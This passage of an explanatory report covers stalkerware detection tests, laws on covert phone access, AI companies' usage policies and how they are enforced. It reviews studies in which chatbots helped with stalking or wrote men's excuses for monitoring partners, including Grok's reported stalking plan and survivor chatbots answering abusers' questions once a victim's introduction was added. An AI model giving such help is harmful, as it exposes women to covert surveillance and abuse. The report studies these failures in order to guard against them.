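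The 2025 test reported by the Coalition Against Stalkerware shows how much that would help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and AV-Comparatives chose the 17 apps from popular products, counting identical rebranded copies as one. In September 2025, they bought the most expensive licence for each and installed the apps one at a time on a Samsung phone, following the vendors' instructions. They then ran 13 security apps against each one, with up to three scans, and counted a detection only if the security app clearly warned the user. They didn't publish the names of the stalkerware, partly so that abusers couldn't look up which security apps would miss it.

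The products detected between 53% and 100% of the 17 apps tested. Malwarebytes found all 17, four products found 16, and five others found 14 or 15. G Data found 11, Trend Micro 10 and Google Play Protect nine. Each app is worth about six percentage points, so the difference between 94% and 100% means little, but the difference between nine apps and 17 means much more.

Google's result matters most because its scanner is already on many Android phones. The low score didn't surprise EFF, since some stalkerware makers write their installation instructions with that scanner in mind. Results also go out of date. EFF's comparison with the 2021 test shows that G Data was the only product to detect everything that year, but it missed six of the 17 four years later.

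A detection can still leave the target in danger if the warning is vague. Most of the products displayed something like "Threat detected" or "Malware detected", and most recommended immediate removal without explaining the risk. A woman who sees that message may assume she has picked up an ordinary virus and remove it. The man monitoring her then stops receiving data and can guess why, which may provoke him before she has anywhere safe to go. She may also have deleted evidence that the police could have used.

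A useful warning would explain that the app can read her messages or follow her location, and that removing it may alert whoever installed it. According to the full test report, listed here under the Coalition Against Stalkerware, only Kaspersky's product warned about the consequences of immediate removal. None of the 13 products tested removed stalkerware automatically, which the testers considered correct. But all 13 showed their alerts on the phone, where stalkerware that captures the screen could pass them on to the abuser. The coalition recommends sending alerts through a separate channel such as email, though that only helps if the abuser can't read her email too.

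A clean security scan may wrongly reassure a woman whose boyfriend is reading her phone. Security apps look for software, so a scan won't detect him if he just unlocks the phone with her passcode.

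## What do the law and AI companies' rules forbid?

A man who secretly reads his girlfriend's messages may be committing a crime. In the United States, which crime it is depends partly on where the messages are when he reads them. Separate federal statutes cover opening her phone, logging in to her email from his own laptop, and installing software that copies her messages as they arrive. British and European laws categorize these acts differently.

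### Three US statutes

The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, usually called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one was allowed, and obtain information. Its definition of a computer is wide enough to include a smartphone. A first offence of this kind carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person did it to further another crime or a civil wrong.

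If the boyfriend guessed her passcode, he plainly had no authorisation. The case is harder if she gave him the code so he could read out directions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted parts for a bad reason. The boyfriend's lawyer could argue that the passcode opened the whole phone, and a prosecutor could answer that she had let him use only the maps. It's unclear who would win, because the Court didn't decide whether such a limit counts if the technology doesn't enforce it.

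The Stored Communications Act protects messages held by a service provider, such as email on a company's servers. It applies to someone who, without authorisation, gets into a "facility" that provides a communication service and obtains a stored message. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a police officer's wife had taken a dispatcher's phone from an unlocked locker and looked at the texts and pictures on it. A federal appeals court held that a phone is not a "facility", so the Act didn't apply. The Act can therefore cover a copy of a photo in an online backup even though it doesn't cover the photo on the phone.

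A third statute, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2021), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept someone's communications, to try to, or to get someone else to do it. Courts have mostly taken "intercept" to mean capturing a message while it is being sent, so stalkerware that copies each message in transit could count, but scrolling through last week's messages wouldn't. The penalty is up to five years in prison, and the target can also sue.

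The U.S. Code (2023) makes an exception that lets a private person record a communication if he is a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed beforehand, unless his purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. So federal law generally lets the man record his own calls with his girlfriend, but not her calls with her sister unless one of the two women agrees. Some states require everyone's consent.

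### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits the kitchen case better. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Typing in a passcode is enough, and the person doesn't have to defeat any security, do any damage or even succeed. The maximum sentence is two years.

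Access is unauthorised under this Act when the person isn't entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from someone who is. In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that permission to view some data doesn't extend to other data of a similar kind. On that reading, someone given a passcode to look up directions doesn't have permission to read messages. The prosecution must also prove that the accused knew the access was unauthorised, and his obvious defence is that the phone's owner gave him the passcode.

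Coercive control is a separate offence in England and Wales under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offender must repeatedly or continuously behave in a controlling or coercive way towards a partner, former partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, meaning that they feared violence on at least two occasions or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. It is an offence only if the offender knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect.

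Covert monitoring doesn't fit this offence well because a woman who doesn't know about it can't yet be afraid of it. But once the man starts using what he has read, for example by confronting her about a message to her sister and then about another, the monitoring becomes part of a pattern that she can feel and describe to the police.

The European Union's new rules avoid some of this difficulty. Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence covers tracking and monitoring with technology, as Lyu and colleagues note. Article 6 requires member states to criminalize repeated or continuous surveillance of someone with technology, without consent or legal authority, to track or monitor their movements and activities. A single look through a phone would not be enough. The conduct must be likely to cause serious harm, but the victim doesn't need to have noticed it. Member states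 must set the maximum sentence at one year or more.

Governments have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, its prosecutors have to rely on whatever older offences it has, such as unauthorised access or breach of the secrecy of correspondence.

### Spouses, owners, parents, employers and the dead

None of the statutes above contains an exception for spouses. In 1974, a US federal appeals court nevertheless held that Congress had not meant the interception ban to cover a husband who recorded his wife's calls at home. Another appeals court, which had been bound by that precedent, abandoned it in *Glazner v. Glazner* (2003), and most US courts now apply the ban to married couples.

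Owning the phone matters more, because these laws depend on who was entitled to authorise the access. An abuser who bought the victim's phone can claim that he was. Freed and colleagues' interviews showed that this situation is common. His claim is much weaker for her email account, which he doesn't own even if he pays for the phone she reads it on. Buying the phone also doesn't make him a party to her conversations, so it doesn't exempt him from the US ban on interception.

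The law gives parents the most leeway, when they monitor their own children. *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998) concerned a mother who had taped her 14-year-old daughter's phone calls during a custody dispute. A US appeals court held that a parent can consent to a recording on a child's behalf, but only if the parent believes, in good faith and on objectively reasonable grounds, that doing so is necessary for the child's best interests. A parent who mainly wants to hear what the other parent is saying wouldn't meet that test. In England and Wales, the coercive control offence excludes a parent's behaviour towards a child under 16, although other offences, including child cruelty, still apply. The preamble to the EU directive also accepts that parents may have legitimate reasons to monitor their children.

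Employers usually justify monitoring by giving employees notice of it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. US law gives employers more freedom. A company that runs its own email system can generally read the mail stored on it, but this doesn't entitle a manager to open an employee's personal account, even on a work phone.

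Relatives often want the photos and messages on a dead person's phone, and their legal right to them depends on where they live. Most US states have adopted a version of a model law that lets an executor obtain the contents of a dead person's messages from a provider only if that person had consented, for example in a will or an account setting. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, by contrast, held in 2018 that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her Facebook account, including the messages. Under either approach, the living people who wrote to the dead person still have interests at stake.

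### Cases against stalkerware sellers

In September 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, alleged that SpyFone's apps let buyers secretly follow a person's movements, phone use and online activity, and that poor security had exposed the data to hackers. In a settlement, the FTC banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. The company also had to delete the data it had collected illegally and tell the owners of monitored phones what had happened. In December 2025, the FTC refused Zuckerman's request to lift or relax the order.

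The FTC can't send anyone to prison, but criminal prosecutors can use Section 2512 of the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011). It bans making, selling or advertising a device while knowing that its design makes it primarily useful for secret interception.

Prosecutors have rarely used this law against stalkerware. According to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026), the case against Bryan Fleming, founder of pcTattletale, was only the second federal stalkerware prosecution in a decade. Malwarebytes described the product as software sold for monitoring employees and children, but Fleming's company also marketed it for spying on spouses without their consent, according to The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. Such marketing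 helps prosecutors, who have to show what the product was mainly for.

Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. The Record and CyberScoop both describe a single charge based on the ban on interception devices, though Malwarebytes' early report listed hacking and conspiracy among the charges he admitted. A judge in San Diego later gave him a $5,000 fine and supervised release, with no prison time beyond the one day he had already served. The maker of StealthGenie, convicted in 2014, also avoided prison but paid $500,000.

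A $5,000 fine alone is unlikely to deter a profitable company. The conviction may still matter to payment firms, advertisers and web hosts, which have a recent example of a court treating this business as a crime.

### Is the AI company liable?

The user's legal liability is fairly settled. A man who gets into his girlfriend's email by following a chatbot's instructions is as guilty as one who worked out how to do it himself. The liability of the company that supplied the chatbot is much less clear.

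The section 2512 offence would be hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because it isn't primarily useful for intercepting messages. A developer who used the same model to build an app for catching cheating girlfriends would be at greater risk. Under American law, offering a service that people misuse is usually not enough to make someone liable for helping them commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their platforms and recommendation systems.

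But a chatbot writes the content itself, which those platforms mostly didn't do. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. That defence looks weaker if the company's own model wrote the instructions, but courts have not settled the point. Even if the defence failed, a target would still need to show that the company owed her some duty and that the chatbot's reply contributed to the harm.

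RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a shooting at Florida State University, to find out whether the company could be criminally liable for what its chatbot had told the gunman. An investigation does not establish liability, and this one concerns a far more serious crime than covertly accessing someone's phone data.

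### What happened to the UK's chatbot amendments

The UK came close to making some chatbot failures a crime. The House of Lords approved a group of amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm RPC. One of them appears in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The domestic violence charity Refuge was also arguing for regulation at the time. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* reports that Refuge and two universities had found chatbots giving advice on stalking someone without their knowledge.

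The main chatbot amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content, to assess its risks inadequately, or to fail to manage them. A company could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and gave users a way to report bad content. The amendment covered illegal content shown to users of any age, so RPC describes the offence too narrowly when it says that, for adult users, it was limited to terrorism, violence and public safety.

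The amendment probably would not have covered every request for help with reading a partner's phone, since instructions for getting into a phone are not always illegal in themselves. For users under 18, it also listed content that puts people's privacy at risk, so it might have covered a 17-year-old boy asking about his girlfriend's phone even where it would not have covered an adult asking the same thing. Another amendment created a right to seek a court order against a chatbot's provider, but it protected people from content made available "to them", which describes the chatbot's user. It would not have helped a woman whose boyfriend had used a chatbot against her.

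The government opposed the amendments, and the House of Commons rejected them. According to the House of Commons Library (2026), they were among 532 changes the Lords made to the bill, 27 of them against the government's wishes. Instead of the new offences, the Commons proposed requiring ministers to report on progress by the end of the year.

Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign in the Lords, called this "process not action" in the debate of 16 April recorded by Parallel Parliament. The minister, Lord Hanson, said that they shared an aim and disagreed only about how to reach it. The government thought the existing Online Safety Act was the most effective and enforceable way. Kidron answered that the planned regulations didn't cover enforcement or redress, and left parents and children with nowhere to go. The Lords then voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, according to UK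 Parliament, so the amendments were dropped.

The provision that became law, section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lets ministers make regulations later that extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. The regulations must aim to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences". Kidron was only partly right about enforcement, since the regulations can let the regulator, Ofcom, investigate and fine AI companies. They can also require complaints procedures, but they don't have to, and the section doesn't mention a right for a victim to sue.

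The list of priority offences includes stalking and coercive control but not the basic Computer Misuse Act offence. So future rules could require companies to reduce the risk that people use their assistants to monitor a partner persistently, but require less to stop someone from secretly looking through a partner's phone once.

For now, whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how it works. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) sets out three conditions that a chatbot must meet to be outside the Act: its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. A chatbot that answers questions about spyware can therefore be outside the Act, but adding web search brings it inside. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that if a user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the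 forum has the same duties as if a person had written it.

On 8 December 2026, ministers opened a consultation on closing this gap. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027 and covers tools that act on a user's behalf, and regulations will follow in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies that broke the new duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

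### What the companies' own rules ban

AI companies don't have to wait for legislation, and all the large ones already have rules that would cover the man in the kitchen in some way. Some mention monitoring people in the rule, while others rely on a general ban.

| Rules | Is monitoring people without consent named? | Wider bans that could apply | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Yes, for people's private or sensitive information | Breaching another person's system, illicit activities | Safe use with as much freedom as possible |
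| Anthropic, usage policy, September 2025 | Yes, for a person's location or communications, and for tools that monitor devices | Unauthorised access, bypassing security controls | Keeping users safe and use responsible |
| Google, generative AI prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Yes | Illegal activity, violating privacy rights | Responsible and legal use |
| xAI, acceptable use policy, 2025 | No | Breaking the law, violating a person's privacy | Freedom for users who act safely and don't harm people |
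| Meta, Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | No | Collecting private information without a legal right to it, harassment, malicious code | Safe and fair use |
| DeepSeek, terms of use, 2025 | No | Unlawful use, infringing other people's rights | Mainly compliance with the law |

None of these policies singles out a partner's phone, but their wording affects how they apply to one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids attempts to monitor or profile people's private information "without their authorization". The authorization must come from the person whose information it is, so a man can't provide it himself because he bought the phone. Google's and Anthropic's policies also refer to the consent of the person being monitored. Meta's rule makes an exception for anyone with a legal right to the information, so the uncertainty about passcodes and ownership applies there too.

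Broad wording can also forbid too much. OpenAI forbids evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Read literally, this rule would have barred jessmaeve's partner from asking ChatGPT whether she was a narcissist, but it would also bar someone from asking whether a boss's emails sound manipulative. OpenAI's examples, such as social scoring, suggest that the company had neither case in mind.

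OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which apply to products sold through its services, prohibit spyware intended to gain access without consent. They also ban tracking equipment "marketed for clandestine monitoring". A seller could try to get around the second ban by advertising a dual-use app as a child safety product, as stalkerware makers did in the app stores.

Usage policies set out what customers may do. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents about how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Faithfulness comes first, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In this case, the intent is the boyfriend's. His girlfriend is not part of the conversation, so her protection has to come from those boundaries and the other values.

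Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values its model Claude should weigh, along with others such as access to information. It also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Helping someone covertly access a phone is not one of them, so Claude is supposed to use judgement.

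### How a written rule reaches a reply

Companies turn their usage policies into model behaviour in four main ways, since a model doesn't normally look up the policy before it answers. Each can fail without the others detecting it.

The first is training, in which people or other AI models write or score sample replies according to the rules, and the company adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to refuse certain requests, and can do so even when they are worded in ways nobody anticipated. It can also learn the wrong boundary. If most of the training examples about spying involve hackers and strangers, the model may not treat a worried boyfriend's request as the same problem. Lyu and colleagues found this kind of weakness in assistants, which were less likely to refuse a request about a wife or girlfriend than the same request about a stranger.

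Correcting a model in one conversation doesn't change how it responds in the next. Citing the EU directive, Lyu and colleagues told AI systems that a message the systems had written was harmful, and the systems acknowledged this. When the researchers entered the same prompts in new conversations, between 96% and 100% of the prompts that had produced a harmful message did so again. The correction existed only in the text of the first conversation. To change what the next user gets, the company would have to change the model or the software around it.

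Companies can also give the model standing instructions, which it receives along with each conversation. A business that builds an app on another company's model writes its own instructions. For example, a family safety company could instruct its assistant not to help anyone hide the app from the person carrying the phone. Developers can change these instructions quickly and tailor them to a particular product, but their effectiveness depends on the developer writing them well and wanting them to work.

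OpenAI tries to bind developers by contract. Its *Business terms* forbid customers to let their users break the law, violate OpenAI's policies or infringe other people's rights, and its *Service terms* require anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT to make sure it follows the usage policies. Making the builder responsible is reasonable when the builder is a software company with a reputation to lose, but it is less useful when a man builds a custom model to search his partner's journals, because he is the one breaking the rule.

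A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks the request, the reply or both. It can catch a bad answer when the main model fails to refuse, but it can only detect what its designers chose to include. The moderation tool that OpenAI released to developers in September 2024 had categories such as harassment, violence and illicit advice, but none for covert monitoring. No filter can determine from an email summary alone whose inbox it describes. A stricter filter would catch more abusers but also block more survivors who ask how stalkerware works because they think it is on their own phone.

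Account enforcement comes last. OpenAI's policies mention monitoring, loss of access for users who break the rules, and appeals for those who think the company made a mistake. An account's history can reveal a pattern that no single message shows, such as a month of questions about the same woman's whereabouts. But by the time the company sees the pattern, the user may already have what he wanted. Companies also have to act on what they find. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that people used xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs without their consent, and that little had been done to stop it even though xAI had said it would suspend those users.

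Companies mostly cannot use account enforcement to police open-weight models, because a person can run a downloaded copy without an account. Meta's policy still applies to people who download Llama 4, but Meta has no routine way to see what they ask it. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that puts no restrictions on use. A man running R1 on his own computer would not break the licence by asking it about his girlfriend's phone, although acting on the answer could still be a crime.

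## How have assistants responded when tested?

None of the tests described here included a request for help reading a girlfriend's messages without her noticing, so an assistant could do well on any of them and still give that help. Four tests came close. A journalist and a charity each asked chatbots openly about stalking, one academic team used real questions from online forums, and another asked for messages that excuse abuse.

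### Open requests for help with stalking

Assistants can most easily refuse a request when the user nearly admits to stalking. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that she had asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about stalking a former partner. Grok replied with a plan in several phases, from the first days after the break-up to physical violence. The plan named spyware for monitoring the ex's phone and suggested pretexts for getting hold of it. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts, either encouraging her to seek mental health care or refusing to respond at all.

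Few stalkers would say that they were stalkers, so she also tried milder requests about getting close to a classmate, a pop star and a professional athlete. Grok helped each time. In the athlete's case, it said it couldn't help her meet him at his home, but then gave her information about the house. The other chatbots resisted these requests too. None of the milder requests involved anyone's phone, so her only evidence about covert access is the exchange about the ex.

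Harrison Dupré rejected the defence that Grok's reply could help a person being stalked, who might want to know what the stalker is likely to do next. She reasoned that plenty of educational material on stalking already exists and that the detail in the reply suited a stalker better. She seems right about most of the reply. A survivor may well need to know what stalkerware can do, but she has little use for a list of excuses for borrowing someone's phone.

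A few prompts are enough to show that Grok could fail badly, but they are much weaker evidence that the other four chatbots were safe, since a chatbot can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The article doesn't report how often she repeated each prompt or which versions she used. It also mentions that the US Department of Justice had just accused ChatGPT of encouraging a violent stalker.

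The charity Refuge had worse results, though it has published less about them. Emma Pickering, who leads its work on technology-facilitated abuse, told the press that Refuge had asked chatbots how to stalk someone without that person's knowledge and how to post harmful material anonymously. According to CARE, she said the chatbots answered and then added, unprompted, further ways to avoid being traced. Refuge declined to name the chatbots for legal reasons, according to a Times report partly copied to the forum Mumsnet (Imnobody4, 2026, *Chatbots are being used to facilitate violence against women*). They could have been obscure products or the same ones that refused Harrison Dupré. Without names or counts, Pickering's account shows only that some chatbots gave this help at least once.

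News coverage linked these tests to a university report published on the same day. CARE described the report as a partnership between Refuge and the universities of Durham and Swansea. Durham University (2026) lists six authors, none of them from Refuge, and names UK Research and Innovation as the funder. Readers therefore shouldn't extend the report's academic credibility to the tests unless the tests' own method is published.

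*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women. Six of these were about Replika, a companion chatbot, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

### Forum questions with a victim's introduction

Chatbots built for abuse survivors have a harder task than general assistants because they are meant to answer frank questions about spyware. Prakash and colleagues tested two of them, Ruth and Aimee, alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, runs on Claude, and Aimee runs on GPT. The study mainly assessed the quality of advice to survivors, but 54 of its 193 questions appeared to come from abusers.

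The researchers began with 431 questions from earlier studies and used them to find similar ones on Reddit and Quora, bringing the total to 1,183. After discarding those that didn't fit, they sampled 193 that covered every kind of abuse on their list. Two researchers flagged 54 of these because they seemed to reflect an intention to abuse. They had only the text to judge by, so a few of the 54 may have come from frightened people who worded a question badly. Because the team chose questions for variety, 54 out of 193 isn't an estimate of how many people asking about this subject are abusers.

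According to Prakash and colleagues, all four chatbots could assist perpetrators. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the abusive-looking questions, which the researchers found particularly concerning because both were designed for people dealing with partner violence.

The test wasn't designed to check whether chatbots recognize abusers, however. Each question sent to GPT-4o and Claude came with an introduction that presented the user as a victim of partner abuse. The team added it because, in early trials with simpler prompts, the chatbots' answers often took too little account of a survivor's safety. For Ruth and Aimee, which start by asking the user questions, the team wrote introductions that answered those questions in advance. This made sense for the 139 questions from survivors, but it also attached a victim's story to the other 54. After reading that story, a chatbot could easily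 assume that a question about spyware on a certain model of phone was about the user's own phone. It might have refused the same question from a man who said his wife was cheating. The researchers didn't try the questions without the introductions, so their results can't show how much difference the introductions made.

The two-thirds figure is also uncertain. Experts rated GPT-4o's replies to all 193 questions, but they rated the other chatbots on only 49, six of which looked abusive. The paper doesn't specify whether two-thirds means 36 of 54 questions or four of six. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 78% for 36 of 54, and from about 30% to 90% for four of six. The wider interval would be compatible with a chatbot that usually refuses. The paper gives no comparable figure for GPT-4o or Claude.

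Nor was an answer always useful help, since the same chatbots often gave survivors wrong or incomplete advice.

Dual-use apps are a related weakness. Prakash and colleagues observed that chatbots often treated parental control software as legitimate in itself, apparently because app stores allow it, and recommended it without considering whether the phone's user had agreed. They give no count, but this may matter more for covert access than an occasional answer about openly sold spyware, because a chatbot could learn to refuse every request that mentions stalkerware and still recommend an app that does the same thing.

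For the study, the researchers took questions that people had asked online and added an introduction meant to make the chatbots' answers safer. Press coverage made this sound like an attack on the chatbots. The headline of Mehrotra's (2026) Digital Trends article, *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, implied that somebody had set out to trick them. A summary from the lead researchers' university, on the same page as NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds*, was closer to that headline than the paper is, because it described testing whether the chatbots "could be induced" to help a perpetrator. The headline has some basis, since an abuser posing as a victim would send much the same prompts. But the study didn't compare honest and deceptive users, so it can't show that manipulation was why the chatbots helped.

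The models were also old by the time the headlines appeared. The team tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a February 2025 version of Claude, both without extended reasoning, and presented the results at a security conference in August 2026. The study is better evidence that a chatbot designed for survivors can help abusers than it is of how current assistants behave.

### Messages that excuse abuse

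Lyu and colleagues ran a much larger and more controlled test, but they asked for messages justifying digital abuse rather than for technical help. The results are still relevant to covert access because a system that writes a husband's excuse for tracking his wife has failed to object to the tracking, even if it hasn't told him how to do it.

The 1,600 prompts presented 320 scenarios, each worded in five ways. The scenarios combined five relationships, four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four levels of resistance by the woman.

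| System | Refused | Wrote the message with a warning | Wrote it without a warning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 6 | 5 | 1,589 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 | 96.6% |

No system scored in the middle of the range. The gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is too large for minor changes in scoring to close, but scoring matters more among the best performers. If a warning counted as a refusal, Claude's failure rate would fall from 3.4% to 0.7% and ChatGPT's from 8.9% to 4.6%. Claude's replies with a warning typically called the behaviour wrong or possibly illegal, then recast it as openness or care between partners, and finally gave the excuse the user had asked for.

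The true failure rates for ChatGPT and Claude could be slightly higher than reported. Lyu and colleagues used a small language model to classify about 85% of the 9,600 replies. They had trained it on examples labelled by hand and checked it against only 24 others. Two people then reread all 196 replies from ChatGPT and Claude that counted as failures, and agreed on each one. They didn't do the same for the 3,004 apparent refusals, so they were more likely to catch a reply wrongly counted as a failure than one wrongly counted as a refusal.

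The table doesn't rank companies either, because Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Small are lighter models in their makers' ranges. The researchers also sent every prompt through the developer interface without standing instructions. A company's own app includes any instructions and filters the company has added, so people using it could see more refusals.

Gemini's responses differed sharply by type of request. In the same month, it declined to help Harrison Dupré with stalking, yet Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1,586 of the 1,600 excuses. She may have used a different version, and she probably used the app. But her first prompt also made its purpose plain, while a request for a message to one's wife looks like ordinary writing help unless one notices what the message defends. A chatbot's refusal to help with openly stated stalking is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to write such a message.

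### Monitoring a partner

Claude refused 96.6% of prompts overall, but 37 of its 54 failures involved tracking or monitoring, a category that included watching someone's location or online accounts. It failed on about 9% of those prompts and on less than 2% of the prompts for each other kind of abuse. All 11 messages it wrote without a warning defended monitoring. ChatGPT's failures were more widely spread, with 48 on monitoring, 49 on sexual harassment, 35 on threats and 10 on the abuse of intimate images.

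The monitoring prompts are the nearest thing in the study to covert access. Broken down by relationship, the failures look like this, out of 80 prompts in each cell:

| The woman is the user's | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wife or live-in partner | 19 | 19 |
| Long-term partner | 11 | 19 |
| Former partner | 4 | 3 |
| Date, or someone he is pursuing | 2 | 3 |
| Stranger or slight acquaintance | 1 | 4 |

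When a man wanted to justify monitoring the woman he lived with, as the man in the kitchen did, Claude and ChatGPT each wrote the message about 24% of the time, so Claude's advantage over ChatGPT disappeared. Each rate comes from only 16 scenarios, each worded five ways, so 19 failures could come from as few as four scenarios.

Both systems did much better on prompts about former partners than on those where the couple was still together. Across all four kinds of abuse, each system failed on only seven of 320 prompts about an ex. Former partners are a serious danger in practice, and both systems seem to have recognised that the user had no legitimate reason to monitor an ex.

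Lyu and colleagues report that Claude's odds of failure were 36.92 times as high for prompts about a wife or live-in partner as for prompts about a stranger. Claude failed on 30 of 320 prompts about a wife or live-in partner and refused the other 290, so the odds of failure were 30/290, or about 0.103. For strangers, it failed once and refused 319 times, so the odds were 1/319, or about 0.0031. The odds ratio from these counts is about 33. The published figure differs because it comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for the kind of abuse.

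The "37 times" figure is mostly noise because it depends heavily on the single failure involving a stranger. With two such failures, the ratio would have been about 16, and with none, it would have been infinite. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 275. It is still reasonable to conclude that Claude failed much more often when the woman was the user's wife.

The better evidence for a partner effect comes from a second experiment, which used 300 matched pairs of prompts per system. One prompt in each pair described the woman with a phrase such as "my wife" or "my girlfriend of ten years", and the other used one such as "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". ChatGPT failed 4.4 times as often when the woman was described as a partner, and Claude failed 10.8 times as often. The prompts in each pair were otherwise identical, so the description must have caused the difference.

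Lyu and colleagues chose the matched pairs mostly from scenarios in which systems had already failed, so the multipliers don't show how common failure is. The researchers also don't report the counts behind the multipliers. The main test provides a rough check. In that test, ChatGPT's failure rate for wives and long-term partners was 5 times its rate for strangers, close to the 4.4 from the matched pairs. For Claude, the ratio was 21.5, about double its matched-pair result, which is unsurprising for a ratio with only one failure in its denominator.

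The researchers suggest two reasons why naming a partner matters: the text about couples that the models learned from describes harmless and harmful behaviour in similar language, and words like "wife" carry associations of reconciliation and legitimate authority. Monitoring fits the first explanation well, since many couples agree to share their locations and write about it without any hint of abuse. The study observed only the replies, so it can't show which explanation is right.

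### When she objects

Claude and ChatGPT responded differently to signs that the woman objected. In the mildest 400 prompts, she had gone quiet or was avoiding the man. In three further sets of 400, she had said she was uncomfortable, had told him to stop, or had acted to protect herself, for example by blocking him or consulting a lawyer. Claude failed on 29, 10, 14 and 1 prompts respectively, so it almost always refused once she had acted to protect herself.

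Lyu and colleagues report that ChatGPT's failure rate fell from 20.5% at the mildest level to 9.0% at the strongest, but the decline was not steady. Their supplement lists 82, 15, 9 and 36 failures at the four levels. ChatGPT failed on only 3% of prompts at the two middle levels, then failed four times as often when the woman had blocked the man or seen a lawyer as when she had only told him to stop. Of the 36 failures at the strongest level, 33 involved a wife or long-term partner.

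ChatGPT was more willing to write a man's excuses when his partner might already have been trying to get away from him. It isn't clear why. Perhaps asking for help with a message to a wife who has hired a lawyer resembles an ordinary request in a marital dispute, where each side wants to explain itself.

The study's mildest prompts are the most relevant to covert access. A woman who doesn't know that someone is reading her phone can't tell him to stop, so the request will never contain the objection that made both systems more careful. Even the mildest prompts described a woman who was uneasy about something, but the girlfriend in the kitchen example isn't uneasy.

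The history of consent had a less consistent effect. Claude failed on 23 of 400 prompts in which the woman had never agreed, but on only three of 400 in which she had explicitly withdrawn her consent. ChatGPT failed on 10% or 11% of prompts in both cases. Claude may have been reacting more to an explicit refusal than to a lack of consent. That would be a problem in judging covert access, because the target usually hasn't had the chance to agree or refuse.

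### What a legal warning changed

The four systems that almost never refused did so nearly every time when the prompt began with a short preamble. Lyu and colleagues added this preamble to one wording of each of the 320 scenarios. It placed the request under the EU directive on violence against women, described replies that supported digital abuse as harmful, and told the system to take this into account. With the preamble, the six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 prompts. Mistral Small, which had refused none before, refused all 320.

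This shows that the models were able to follow a rule about abuse, so inability to do so doesn't explain the earlier results. It doesn't show that they could recognise abuse for themselves, because the preamble had more or less told them what they were looking at.

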